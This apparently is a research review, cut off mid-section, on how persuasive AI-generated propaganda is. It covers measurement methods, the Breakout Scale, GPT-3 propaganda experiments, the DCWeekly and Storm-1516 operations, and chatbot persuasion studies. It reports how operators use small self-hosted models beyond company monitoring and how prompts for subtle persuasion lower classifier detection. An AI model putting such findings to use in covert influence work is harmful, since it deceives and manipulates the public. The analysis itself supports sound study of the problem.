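# Does AI-Generated Propaganda Persuade, and When Does Obviously Synthetic Imagery Backfire?

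## What counts as AI-generated propaganda, and what would show that it works?

AI-generated propaganda is text, imagery, audio or video that someone makes wholly or partly with generative AI and spreads to shift opinion in favour of a political actor. Generative AI is software that has learned patterns from large collections of existing material and produces new material on request, such as a news story, a cloned voice or a photograph of an event that never happened. Governments, hired firms and politically motivated individuals all use it for propaganda, but the effect on the people who see the results is harder to establish. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

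### Definitions

Scholars' definitions of propaganda long predate AI and do not require lying. Among the definitions in the University of Illinois' *What is Propaganda?*, Jacques Ellul's (1965) covers only the methods of an organised group, while Terence Qualter's (1962) also includes those of a lone individual. Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell (1986) describe propaganda as a "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" that serves the propagandist's aims. Under this definition, propaganda can be accurate and openly name its source. O'Donnell and Jowett (2018), in *What Is Propaganda*, class the director John Ford's wartime film *The Battle of Midway* as "white" propaganda. Ford filmed the real battle and the audience knew the source, but he added flashbacks of an American family to imply that an attack on them was an attack on every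 American. AI-generated propaganda may likewise be true, false or a mixture of both.

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape public opinion, usually by hiding who is behind it. Definitions differ on whether secrecy and state involvement are required. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats concealment as typical, whereas *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* requires at least some covert activity. The Atlantic Council (2021) reserves the term "geopolitical influence operations" for those that a state coordinates or supports, which would leave out many of the marketing and technology firms that Anthropic caught selling such work to clients. The broader sense, with or without state involvement, is more useful here. Propaganda can also exist outside influence operations,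 as when a candidate posts an AI image under her own name.

### Three kinds of AI content

What the audience has to believe depends on the kind of content.

Some AI-generated text passes as human writing. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories under the reporters' names in small and medium-sized news outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill as saying the stories read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Readers of such stories have no particular reason to think about AI.

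Realistic fakes are images, audio or video that look or sound like a record of something real. The best-known type is the deepfake, which shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. Others show invented witnesses or events. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

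Openly artificial images, such as cartoons, fantasy scenes and the Iranian Lego-style videos, are not meant to pass as records of real events. They are one kind of visibly synthetic content, which ordinary viewers recognise as AI-made from its look. Visibly synthetic content also includes failed attempts at realistic fakes and much AI slop (cheap, low-quality, mass-produced AI content). The maker's intention matters because viewers who spot a failed fake have caught someone trying to deceive them, unlike viewers of a toy-figure cartoon. Viewers can also learn that AI was involved from a disclosure label attached to the content, even when the picture shows no sign of it.

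### From exposure to action

Before a message changes anything in politics, a person must be shown it, notice it, believe or at least enjoy it, change an attitude because of it, keep the new attitude for some time, and then act differently, such as by voting, donating or staying at home. Enjoyment counts because people share jokes and songs that they don't take as fact. With most messages, most people don't reach the last step. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026) make this point in *Maps Without Destinations* with a shorter list of steps, in which a person may see a message without processing it, process it without believing it, and believe it without acting on it.

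No common research method covers the whole chain.

Survey experiments measure the middle steps, belief and attitude. Researchers recruit participants, show some of them a message and ask how far they agree with a statement. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, note that studies of AI persuasion generally rely on this kind of self-reported agreement, after either a static text or a conversation. Putting the message on the participant's screen guarantees the first step and more or less guarantees the second. Researchers can tell whether the change lasts only if they follow up weeks later, and they seldom measure what participants do. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory: getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, changing one's mind has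 real downsides, and competing views may dilute the influence of any one source.

Field experiments randomise contact with people in their ordinary lives, for instance by sending campaign mail to some households and not others, and then measure attitudes or behaviour. They come closest to the end of the chain. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin cite two relevant studies, both from before generative AI. Robert Bond and colleagues (2012) studied 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US elections and found that social messages influenced actual voting, with much of the effect coming through friends. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and their best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in US general elections was close to zero. The results differ but are compatible, since the first concerns whether people vote and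 the second concerns which candidate they choose.

Platform data, meaning counts of views, posts, shares and replies, cover the start of the chain. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill and Patrick Warren, also of Clemson, describe a careful use of these data. They followed 11 fabricated stories that a Russian campaign, Storm-1516, had spread about extravagant purchases by the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Each story contained a word that people had hardly ever used alongside his name, such as "yacht" or "Cartier". The researchers measured what share of X posts mentioning Zelenskyy also contained that word, before and after the story appeared. The share was near zero beforehand and averaged about 8% in the week after a story's launch.

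That effect is real and measured against a baseline, but it is on what people talk about, and a keyword count also includes posts that mock or debunk a story. Linvill answers that the campaign aims to influence the conversation because policymakers may mistake what people discuss for what they believe. If so, an operation could succeed without persuading any of the people who repeat its stories.

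Threat reports, in which AI companies or platforms describe accounts they have banned, start with how a campaign is produced, before it reaches an audience. Anthropic can watch an operator plan a campaign and draft the material, but once the content goes live, it has to rely on public reporting and data from other companies. It also selects cases for being notable or novel, so they are a poor guide to how common or successful such operations are.

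### How to compute a persuasive effect

Suppose that researchers divide a sample at random into two groups. The comparison group sees no message, and 30% of its members agree with some claim. The other group reads a propaganda article first, and 38% agree. The persuasive effect is the difference:

38% − 30% = 8 percentage points.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the article, so the comparison group shows what the readers would have thought without it. That justifies subtracting the 30% who would have agreed anyway, which leaves an effect of 8 percentage points. The headline "38% of readers believed the propaganda" would be accurate but would overstate the effect nearly fivefold.

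The 8 points are also a net figure. For example, 12 readers in every 100 may have moved towards the claim and 4 away from it. The figure is subject to sampling error. With 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 14 points, and with 100 in each it includes zero. Some studies question the same people before and after they see the message, with no comparison group. This costs less, but researchers cannot then separate the message's effect from that of anything else that changed the answers in between, including having already answered the question once.

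An effect of 8 points also doesn't show how the message worked, because either manipulation or rational persuasion could produce it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which relies on honest argument. They report that researchers disagree about where to draw the line.

Some invented numbers illustrate what the figure would mean outside the survey. Suppose a post is shown to 100,000 people and half of them read it. If the 8 points hold for those readers, 4,000 more people agree with the claim than otherwise would. If half the gain survives a month, 2,000 remain. If one in twenty of them acts on the claim, the post has led 100 people to act. The share of people who read the post affects this result as much as the quality of the writing does, but a survey experiment measures only the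 effect of the writing.

### Why views and likes are not persuasion

Langlois-Berthelot and Janin call the number of views a very weak indicator because it measures potential access to a message, not what followed. Views also exceed reach, the number of different people who saw the content, because they include repeat showings to the same person. Likes often come from people who already agreed, and neither views nor likes come with a comparison group.

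Both can also be fake. Anthropic describes a commercial platform, linked to a technology company in Istanbul, that managed about a thousand fake X accounts for use in Malaysian politics. Its dashboard let users set how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Researchers therefore look for authentic engagement, meaning likes, shares and replies from real people outside the operation's own accounts.

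Operators have their own reasons to exaggerate their results. Ben Nimmo, who has investigated influence operations since 2014, gave an example in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca. Before the 2018 US midterms, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", claimed that it had already interfered in the election. It had actually run perhaps 100 Instagram accounts, which were already gone.

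An operation's polish, like its volume, is a poor guide to whether it works. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a Russia-linked operation that used ChatGPT to build a credible-looking research institute, with papers and the names of real experts who had never agreed to appear. Its posts reached few people. Low reach doesn't prove that an operation failed, though, because a story that few people see can still matter if one of them is close to a decision.

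### The Breakout Scale

Investigators still need a way to tell a serious operation from a negligible one while it is running. The usual tool is the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). It is based on how many communities the content reaches and on how many platforms. A community here is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or a local paper's readership. Platforms include newspapers and the public statements of celebrities. Most of the examples below come from a later essay by Nimmo, in a collection that Jackson and Smith (2022) introduce in *What It Takes to Investigate Influence Operations*.

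| Category | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | The content stays in one community on one platform. | Twitter bots that only retweet one another |
| Two | It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without leaving its community. | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, mostly to no response |
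| Three | It spreads on several platforms and through several communities on each. | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, when influencers in four countries picked it up in late 2020 |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically. | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | A celebrity or politician amplifies it. | The UK opposition leader Jeremy Corbyn presenting documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
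| Six | It brings about a policy response or other concrete action, or poses a credible risk of doing so. | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that an influence operation had staged |

Celebrities rank above newspapers because many outlets cover a candidate's words at once, and a pop star's words reach people who do not follow the news. In 2020, a call for violence was enough to qualify for the top category, but the 2022 version requires a detailed and specific sign that the operators both intend and appear able to cause harm. Ratings fit single moments better than whole campaigns. Secondary Infektion, for example, spent years in Category Two, then jumped to Category Five with one leak.

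The Breakout Scale measures how far an influence operation spreads. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as a way to gauge an operation's impact without measuring changes in its targets' behaviour, and Nimmo himself writes of "potential impact". He reasons that an operation has failed if nobody sees it, but hasn't necessarily succeeded if many people do. A low rating is therefore stronger evidence of failure than a high rating is of success. An operation can even reach Category Six without changing public opinion, if a single official takes a false story seriously.

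*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* raises a different objection, that the scale works well for operations meant to go viral but poorly for those that don't need wide exposure. A fake persona that spends months befriending the members of one online group would score a One however much it swayed them. AI makes this work cheaper, so the gap between an operation's score and its influence may grow.

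### Penalty and backfire

In the experiment described earlier, 30% of the comparison group agreed with the claim, compared with 38% of those who read the AI-written article. If a third group read a human-written article on the same subject and 40% of them agreed, the AI version would carry a penalty of 2 points. It would still have persuaded people, and a propagandist who could afford nothing else would be right to use it. If instead only 27% agreed after reading the AI version, it would have backfired, leaving the sender worse off than if it had posted nothing.

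People who argue about synthetic imagery often confuse a penalty with a backfire. A study that compares AI-made with human-made images can find a penalty, but it can't show a backfire unless it also includes a group that saw neither, however much participants say they dislike the AI version. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin warn that a greater volume of messages could cause overload, rejection or even a gain for the opposing side, but they cite no measured case.

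A message can also change both what the audience thinks of the claim or issue (the effect on the message) and what it thinks of whoever made or posted the content (the effect on the sender). These effects can go in opposite directions. Suppose a party posts a visibly synthetic picture about crime, and agreement that crime is rising goes from 30% to 34% while trust in the party drops from 50% to 44%. Whether the post helped the party overall depends on whether it needed agreement or trust more.

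Influence operations usually post through personas that the operators can discard. Distrust of an invented reporter does the operators little harm unless somebody traces the reporter back to them. A party or government that posts under its own name has no such protection.

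## Can AI write propaganda that persuades as well as a human's?

Even before ChatGPT existed, AI could write short propaganda news articles that persuaded nearly as well as those written by humans. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues compared real articles from covert foreign campaigns with articles on the same subjects by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a passage is likely to continue.

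### GPT-3 against real covert propaganda

Goldstein and colleagues started with six English-language articles of 151 to 308 words, all of which journalists or other researchers had traced to covert campaigns probably aligned with the Iranian or Russian state. They summed up each article's main point in a one-sentence thesis. One thesis was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border, and another was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Several of the six theses are false or debatable.

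The researchers generated the AI versions by giving GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the original article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as models of length and style. They generated three articles per topic, 18 in all, and rejected output only if it was too long or too short.

In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each respondent rated four of the six theses, picked at random, without reading anything about them, then read an article on each of the other two and rated those two theses. The ratings made without reading served as the comparison for those made after reading.

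| What respondents had read | Agreed with the thesis | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% | n/a |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% | 19.1 |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the thesis | 45.6% | 21.2 |
| GPT-3, with edited prompts | 46.4% | 22.0 |
| GPT-3, with edited prompts and the best of three articles | 52.7% | 28.3 |

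GPT-3's unselected articles were 3.9 points less persuasive than the original propaganda. Most did about as well as the original on the same topic, but a few did much worse. Two of the 18 never made the claim they were supposed to make, and without them the gap shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers edited the prompts to imitate what a fluent English speaker could add. They replaced the excerpt from the original with their own clean thesis sentence and corrected the language of the three example articles. This also closed most of the gap.

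The 52.7% figure needs more caution because Goldstein and colleagues used the respondents' own answers to pick the best of three AI-written articles on each topic. Some of those articles probably scored highest partly by chance. They did not select the human-written propaganda this way. An operator who wanted the same gain would have to test drafts on readers first, or correctly guess which would persuade best.

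### How much weight the result can bear

The comparison group read nothing, so 19.1 points is the effect of reading one side of a story with no reply. Part of it may be simple learning, since someone who reads that Saudi Arabia promised money for a wall may see no reason to doubt it. The topics also make persuasion easier, because few Americans have a settled opinion on the supply of medicines in Syria, and people with no opinion are easier to persuade than people with a strong one. Respondents gave their ratings right after reading, and nobody asked them again later. All these features probably inflate the effects, but they do so for human and AI articles alike, so they cast more doubt on the size of the effects than on the near-tie between the two.

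The human benchmark was also modest. The original articles contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 38.7% of respondents found them trustworthy, while 52.4% thought them well written. GPT-3's articles did as well or better on both measures. This helps address a concern about the design, because the researchers had given GPT-3 the same point on which they later tested readers, which could have favoured it on agreement but not on style. Matching these articles is still far from matching a skilled propagandist. In the policy brief *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues themselves call for comparisons with expert writers.

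Other early work had similar results. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged whether tweets were true. They recognised false tweets slightly less often when GPT-3 had written them, scoring 0.89, compared with 0.92 for false tweets written by humans.

GPT-3 is now several generations old. Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to persuade at least as well, and treated their figures as a lower bound on how persuasive AI could be relative to human propagandists.

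### A Russian-backed site that switched to AI

Propagandists may not use AI the way researchers do in a laboratory. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied an outlet that adopted AI in the middle of a campaign. The outlet, DCWeekly.org, looked like an American news site, but its journalists were fictional and it belonged to a Russian influence operation. It published thousands of routine stories, and among them it helped spread more than a dozen invented ones, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Members of the US Congress repeated its false story that Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, as did tens of thousands of social media posts.

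DCWeekly's switch to AI can be dated to September 20, 2023. Before then, it copied stories almost word for word from other websites, and the researchers could trace every one, most often to the American site The Gateway Pundit or the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day, the wording was new, and searches for phrases from the stories found no matches. The facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere on the same day, now mostly by Fox News and Russian state media. One story from the first day carried a note that GPT-3 had generated it. Other stray notes showed that the operators had asked for a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, and had used AI to score source articles for importance.

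Wack and colleagues had an almost complete archive of 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times what it had been before. This figure is cautious because output had slumped in the two months before the switch, and the researchers used the busier period before the slump as their baseline.

They also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics. A statistical model sorted the vocabulary into 28 topics and estimated what share of each article belonged to each one. The researchers then calculated the entropy of those shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

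H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of topic i. With natural logarithms, an article entirely on one topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

That average measures how much each article mixed topics, so a site that ran 28 articles, each on a single different topic, would score zero. The change of sources is better evidence that the site covered a wider range of topics. With AI, the operators could translate Russian material and put a partisan slant on mainstream stories that had none, so they no longer depended on a few sites that already wrote in the tone they wanted. Between June and October the site also moved towards international news, crime and guns, and away from US domestic news.

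To test persuasiveness, the researchers picked ten articles at random from each period, all about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and showed them to 880 Americans. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their theses. The older, copied articles did slightly better, but the difference was not significant, and respondents found the site equally credible in both periods. A survey this size would probably have revealed a large loss of persuasiveness, but it could easily have missed one as small as GPT-3's 3.9 points.

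The human-written articles in this comparison also differ from Goldstein's. DCWeekly's earlier articles came from writers at other outlets, and its AI articles were rewrites of human reporting. The survey therefore shows that AI can rework existing news for a propagandist without making it less persuasive, but it doesn't test whether AI could have invented the yacht story.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

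Nobody can observe how many articles DCWeekly would have published that autumn without AI. The only available comparison is with the period before the site adopted AI, and other things may have changed at the same time.

A slow trend, such as a growing budget, can't explain a jump within days of the first leaked prompt, but a sudden event could. The operators might have hired staff or received new money that September, and Wack and colleagues say they cannot rule out such internal changes. The slump beforehand may mean the operation was already reorganising. News could also have affected what it published, because Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, less than three weeks after the switch. To check whether war coverage explained the extra articles about guns and crime, the researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine, and the increase remained.

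The study had no second site run in the same way but without AI. Such a comparison would have made the case much stronger. If the second site's output had stayed level while DCWeekly's more than doubled, causes affecting both sites, such as the news, would have been an unlikely explanation.

The survey assigned articles at random, so it largely avoids this problem. But the two sets of articles differ in date and source as well as in whether AI wrote them. A human-written set drawn from better sources might have persuaded more or fewer people.

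### Recent models against ordinary writers

The largest recent comparison tested paragraphs of political opinion rather than propaganda. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to write at least 100 words on political questions such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. One of three 2025 models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or a version of ChatGPT) then wrote its own paragraph for the same person, who could edit it. The persuasion experiment used pairs of human and AI paragraphs in which the AI had worked from the writer's bullet points.

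In June 2026, a separate group of 7,996 people each read five paragraphs, one of them an off-topic control about something like coral reefs or lighthouses. They rated their agreement with a political proposition from 0 to 100 before and after each paragraph. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the writer's position than the human ones did.

This advantage appeared only in pairs with high "distortion", the researchers' term for the gap between how the human and AI versions made the writer seem. They had measured it earlier by asking readers to rate how confident, clear, knowledgeable and so on the writer of each paragraph seemed. The AI version moved readers 2.87 points further than the human one in high-distortion pairs, but there was no significant difference in low-distortion pairs.

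The most likely explanation is that AI helps weak writers most. It made very hesitant writers sound 18.3 points more confident on a 100-point scale, but the most confident writers only 2.6 points more. If so, pairs with high distortion would often contain a poor human paragraph. The researchers also left out cases in which the writer preferred their own version, which may have favoured the AI a little. The AI's 1.4-point edge was over members of the public, so it is weak evidence about how AI compares with professional propagandists.

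*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, including the GPT-3 experiment, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. However, results varied between studies more than chance would explain, and the data covered live conversations as well as single messages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) cites three studies in which AI matched expert writers at producing static persuasive text.

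### Why larger models add so little

A model from 2020 almost matched real propaganda, but the best evidence suggests that far larger models are not much more persuasive than human writers in single messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested 24 models, from one with 70 million parameters to the leading commercial systems of early 2024. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

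Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy issues, such as border restrictions and the electoral college, for a total of 720. The researchers assigned 25,982 American adults to read one AI message, one human message or nothing, and then asked their opinion on the issue. A message from a model of average size moved attitudes by 5.77 points. Goldstein's team found effects several times larger, but they measured the share of people who agreed, while this study averaged attitudes on a scale, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, one would expect smaller effects on familiar issues like these.

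Size helped, but on a logarithmic scale. Each increase of one unit in the natural logarithm of the parameter count added 1.26 points, so making a model ten times larger added

1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 points.

Going from 100 billion parameters to a trillion gains 2.9 points, the same as going from 1 billion to 10 billion, though it adds 100 times as many parameters. Another curve, which flattens sooner, fitted the data somewhat better. If it holds, a model with 3 trillion parameters would beat one with 300 billion by less than a point. A third curve, which fitted less well, would allow gains of up to 5 points, so the forecast depends a good deal on the choice of curve.

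To find out why, the researchers scored the messages on whether the language was correct, whether they stayed on topic and whether they argued for the assigned side. Small models often failed at one of these, while the two commercial models had perfect scores. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. Large models may be more persuasive only because they meet these basic requirements more reliably, in which case a model that already meets them can't improve further in this way. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the score could reflect something else that nobody measured. But the finding is consistent with the GPT-3 results, where the average recovered when researchers removed two articles that had missed the point.

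None of the 24 models did significantly better than the human messages, which earlier research had found persuasive. Some models with only 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as the commercial ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models' size but didn't train them to persuade, so they can't rule out gains from such training or from conversation with readers. Personal tailoring looks less promising. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 data about individual readers and found its tailored messages no more persuasive than its generic ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring messages.

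### How the text differs

AI and human propaganda can differ in style even when they persuade equally well. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, asked three models to write propaganda on theses drawn from 1,000 news articles, then used software to count rhetorical techniques in the results and in human propaganda. All three models used more loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving (appeals to national or group pride) than the human writers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appealed to fear about four times as often as humans did. It used name-calling about as much as humans, while the other two models used it much less.

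The Norwegian project NxtGenFake reached similar results by coding texts by hand. In *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models*, Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues (2025) had five chatbots from four countries each write more persuasive versions of 19 propaganda articles published before ChatGPT's release. On average, every chatbot used more instances of persuasion techniques than the originals, especially loaded language, but a narrower range of them. Common techniques replaced rarer ones such as name-calling, which made the AI articles more alike. These findings are preliminary because only one researcher had coded the texts.

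Both teams had asked for this kind of rhetoric, one by requesting propaganda and the other by requesting a stronger tone. Neither team tested readers, so the extra rhetoric may have no effect on them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the amount of moral or emotional language in a model's messages did not predict how persuasive the messages were.

AI-written persuasion is heavy-handed by default, but an operator can change that by asking for subtlety. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had four models produce about 65,000 persuasive texts in six languages and tested how well AI classifiers could spot the persuasion. In English, the classifiers did almost 10% better on texts that the models had written freely from a one-sentence summary than on human ones. When the researchers had asked for subtle persuasion, the classifiers did 20% worse.

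Propaganda operators don't always take the trouble to make their articles resemble real journalism. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that the Russian campaign Storm-1516 had used between December 2024 and December 2025. They compared them with human-written articles on similar topics from the regional press group SIPA Ouest-France. The campaign's articles were vaguer, more opinionated and more negative. About 11% of their sentences contained quotations, compared with 32% in the press articles. Nearly 10% of the campaign's articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the press articles.

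This comparison mixes two differences, because the press articles were both honest and written by humans. Icard and colleagues cite an earlier set of French propaganda articles in which annotators found adequate sources in only 35% of cases, against 80% in mainstream articles, so thin sourcing may be common in propaganda generally. The operators' instructions explain some of the rest. One published article still contained the model's checklist of its ten instructions, which included condemning the French president, praising Vladimir Putin and leaving out any mention of other media. That last instruction would lead any writer, human or AI, to quote fewer people.

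### Quality, cost or volume

The clearest gain from AI is in volume. In these experiments, single messages written by AI were about as persuasive as those written by people, and more persuasive than those by weak writers. That advantage is still useful to a foreign operator with poor English, whose articles would otherwise contain the kind of errors Goldstein and colleagues found in the originals.

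Savings are likely, but no one has measured them using an operator's own financial records. Wack and colleagues could count DCWeekly's articles but had no access to its accounts. The French sites offer indirect evidence. Threat researchers at Insikt Group attribute the sites' text to modified versions of Llama 3, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download, and consider models with about 8 billion parameters the most likely candidates. Tests by Icard and colleagues support a link to that family, though they also point to models from the French company Mistral. Models this small are cheap to run on an operator's own machines, where no AI company can monitor or refuse requests. If the scaling results carry over to propaganda, the operator loses little persuasiveness by using them.

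AI also seems to save labour. Icard and colleagues found stray instructions, comments from the model or misplaced English on 50 of the 84 sites, in roughly 9% of the articles. The count is approximate because they used an AI model to search for these errors. An editor would have caught most of them, so the sites apparently often published articles without an editor reading them first.

Combining the GPT-3 and DCWeekly results gives a rough idea of how much publishing more articles could increase persuasion. An unselected GPT-3 article had 83% of the original's effect (19.1 ÷ 23.0), and DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles after switching to AI. If its articles lost the same share of their effect and each found as many readers as before, the site would have persuaded about twice as many people (2.4 × 0.83 ≈ 2.0). The assumption about readers is weak, since doubling the number of articles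 on an obscure website doesn't double its audience.

Volume might also make propaganda more persuasive through repetition. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that many differently worded articles with one message would look like independent voices. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested a version of this on 1,200 people, using posts from two American disinformation campaigns about the 2020 election and COVID-19. Some participants saw identical copies of a post, some saw paraphrases by ChatGPT and some saw unrelated posts. Across the whole sample, neither copies nor paraphrases significantly increased belief in the false claims. Compared with the unrelated posts, the paraphrases did make people think that more others believed the broader story. The copies had a smaller effect, which was not significant. The difference between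 paraphrases and copies was not significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish that rewording works better. Paraphrasing may be more useful for avoiding detection, because software for recognising AI text failed to flag the paraphrases.

Wack and colleagues think DCWeekly's routine articles served mainly as a backdrop, so the site's operators may not have needed them to persuade anyone. A reader who followed a link to the yacht story found it on a site with fresh news every day, and AI made it easier to keep publishing that news.

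## Does AI persuade more in conversation than in a single message?

In single messages, AI is about as persuasive as human writers, but it appears to be more persuasive in live conversation. In the largest test so far, talking with an AI model changed people's opinions 40–50% more than reading a message from the same model. In text conversations, recent models have also been more persuasive than champion debaters.

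### Conversation against a static message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), whose final version appeared in *Science*, tested this. The researchers collected almost 77,000 responses from British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated their agreement with one of 707 political statements, exchanged between two and ten rounds of messages with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statement again. The models were instructed to argue for a set position. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

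Some participants instead read a 200-word message from the model. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than its message did, an increase of 41%. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the messages moved people by about 7 points (2.94 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 7.2 and 3.60 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 6.9) and the conversations by about 10. So a message that takes a minute to read had roughly 70% of the effect of a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

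Argyle and colleagues found that conversation did not make GPT-4 more persuasive. In May 2024, they had it try to change the views of about 3,700 Americans on either immigration or politics in the classroom. A six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly was no more persuasive than one generic message, and the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points. Another version, in which GPT-4 gave no arguments and tried to draw out people's own doubts (a technique called motivational interviewing), often had the weakest effect.

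The two results may differ because people respond to additional claims and not to the back-and-forth itself. Argyle's team wanted to isolate the effect of interaction, and they confirmed that GPT-4 made much the same core arguments in its conversations as in its messages. In Hackenburg's study, a longer conversation gave the model room to make more claims. Later experiments support this explanation, although the two studies also differed in their models, countries and topics.

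### Voters in three elections

Opinions of presidential candidates should be harder to change than opinions on policy. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, which *Nature* published at the same time as the *Science* study. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

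*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that, two months before the 2024 election, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The effect also reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Americans probably had firmer opinions of Trump and Harris than of psychedelics, which may explain the smaller effect in the presidential race.

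These points measure how people felt about the candidates, and a Trump supporter who moves 4 points towards Harris will usually still vote for Trump. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the American conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) says it is unclear whether the effects would occur in real politics.

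### Chatbots against campaign ads and champion debaters

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared two Claude models with persuasive videos, including real 30- to 60-second campaign ads, and found that the chatbots were not consistently more persuasive.

Newer models did better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four of them on almost 13,000 people in August 2025. On average, the chatbots raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an ad. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault kept the ad from playing, so the researchers adapted an estimate from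 their earlier experiments.

They credit the improvement to more capable models. But the chatbots also wrote much more, with a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with 281 in the earlier test of campaign ads, which may explain part of the gain. The instructions had changed too. The earlier ones asked for simple language, rapport and compassion, while the later ones either simply told the model to persuade or told it to use information.

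*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against live humans instead of the videos. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Three of the experiments measured opinions on British policy issues.

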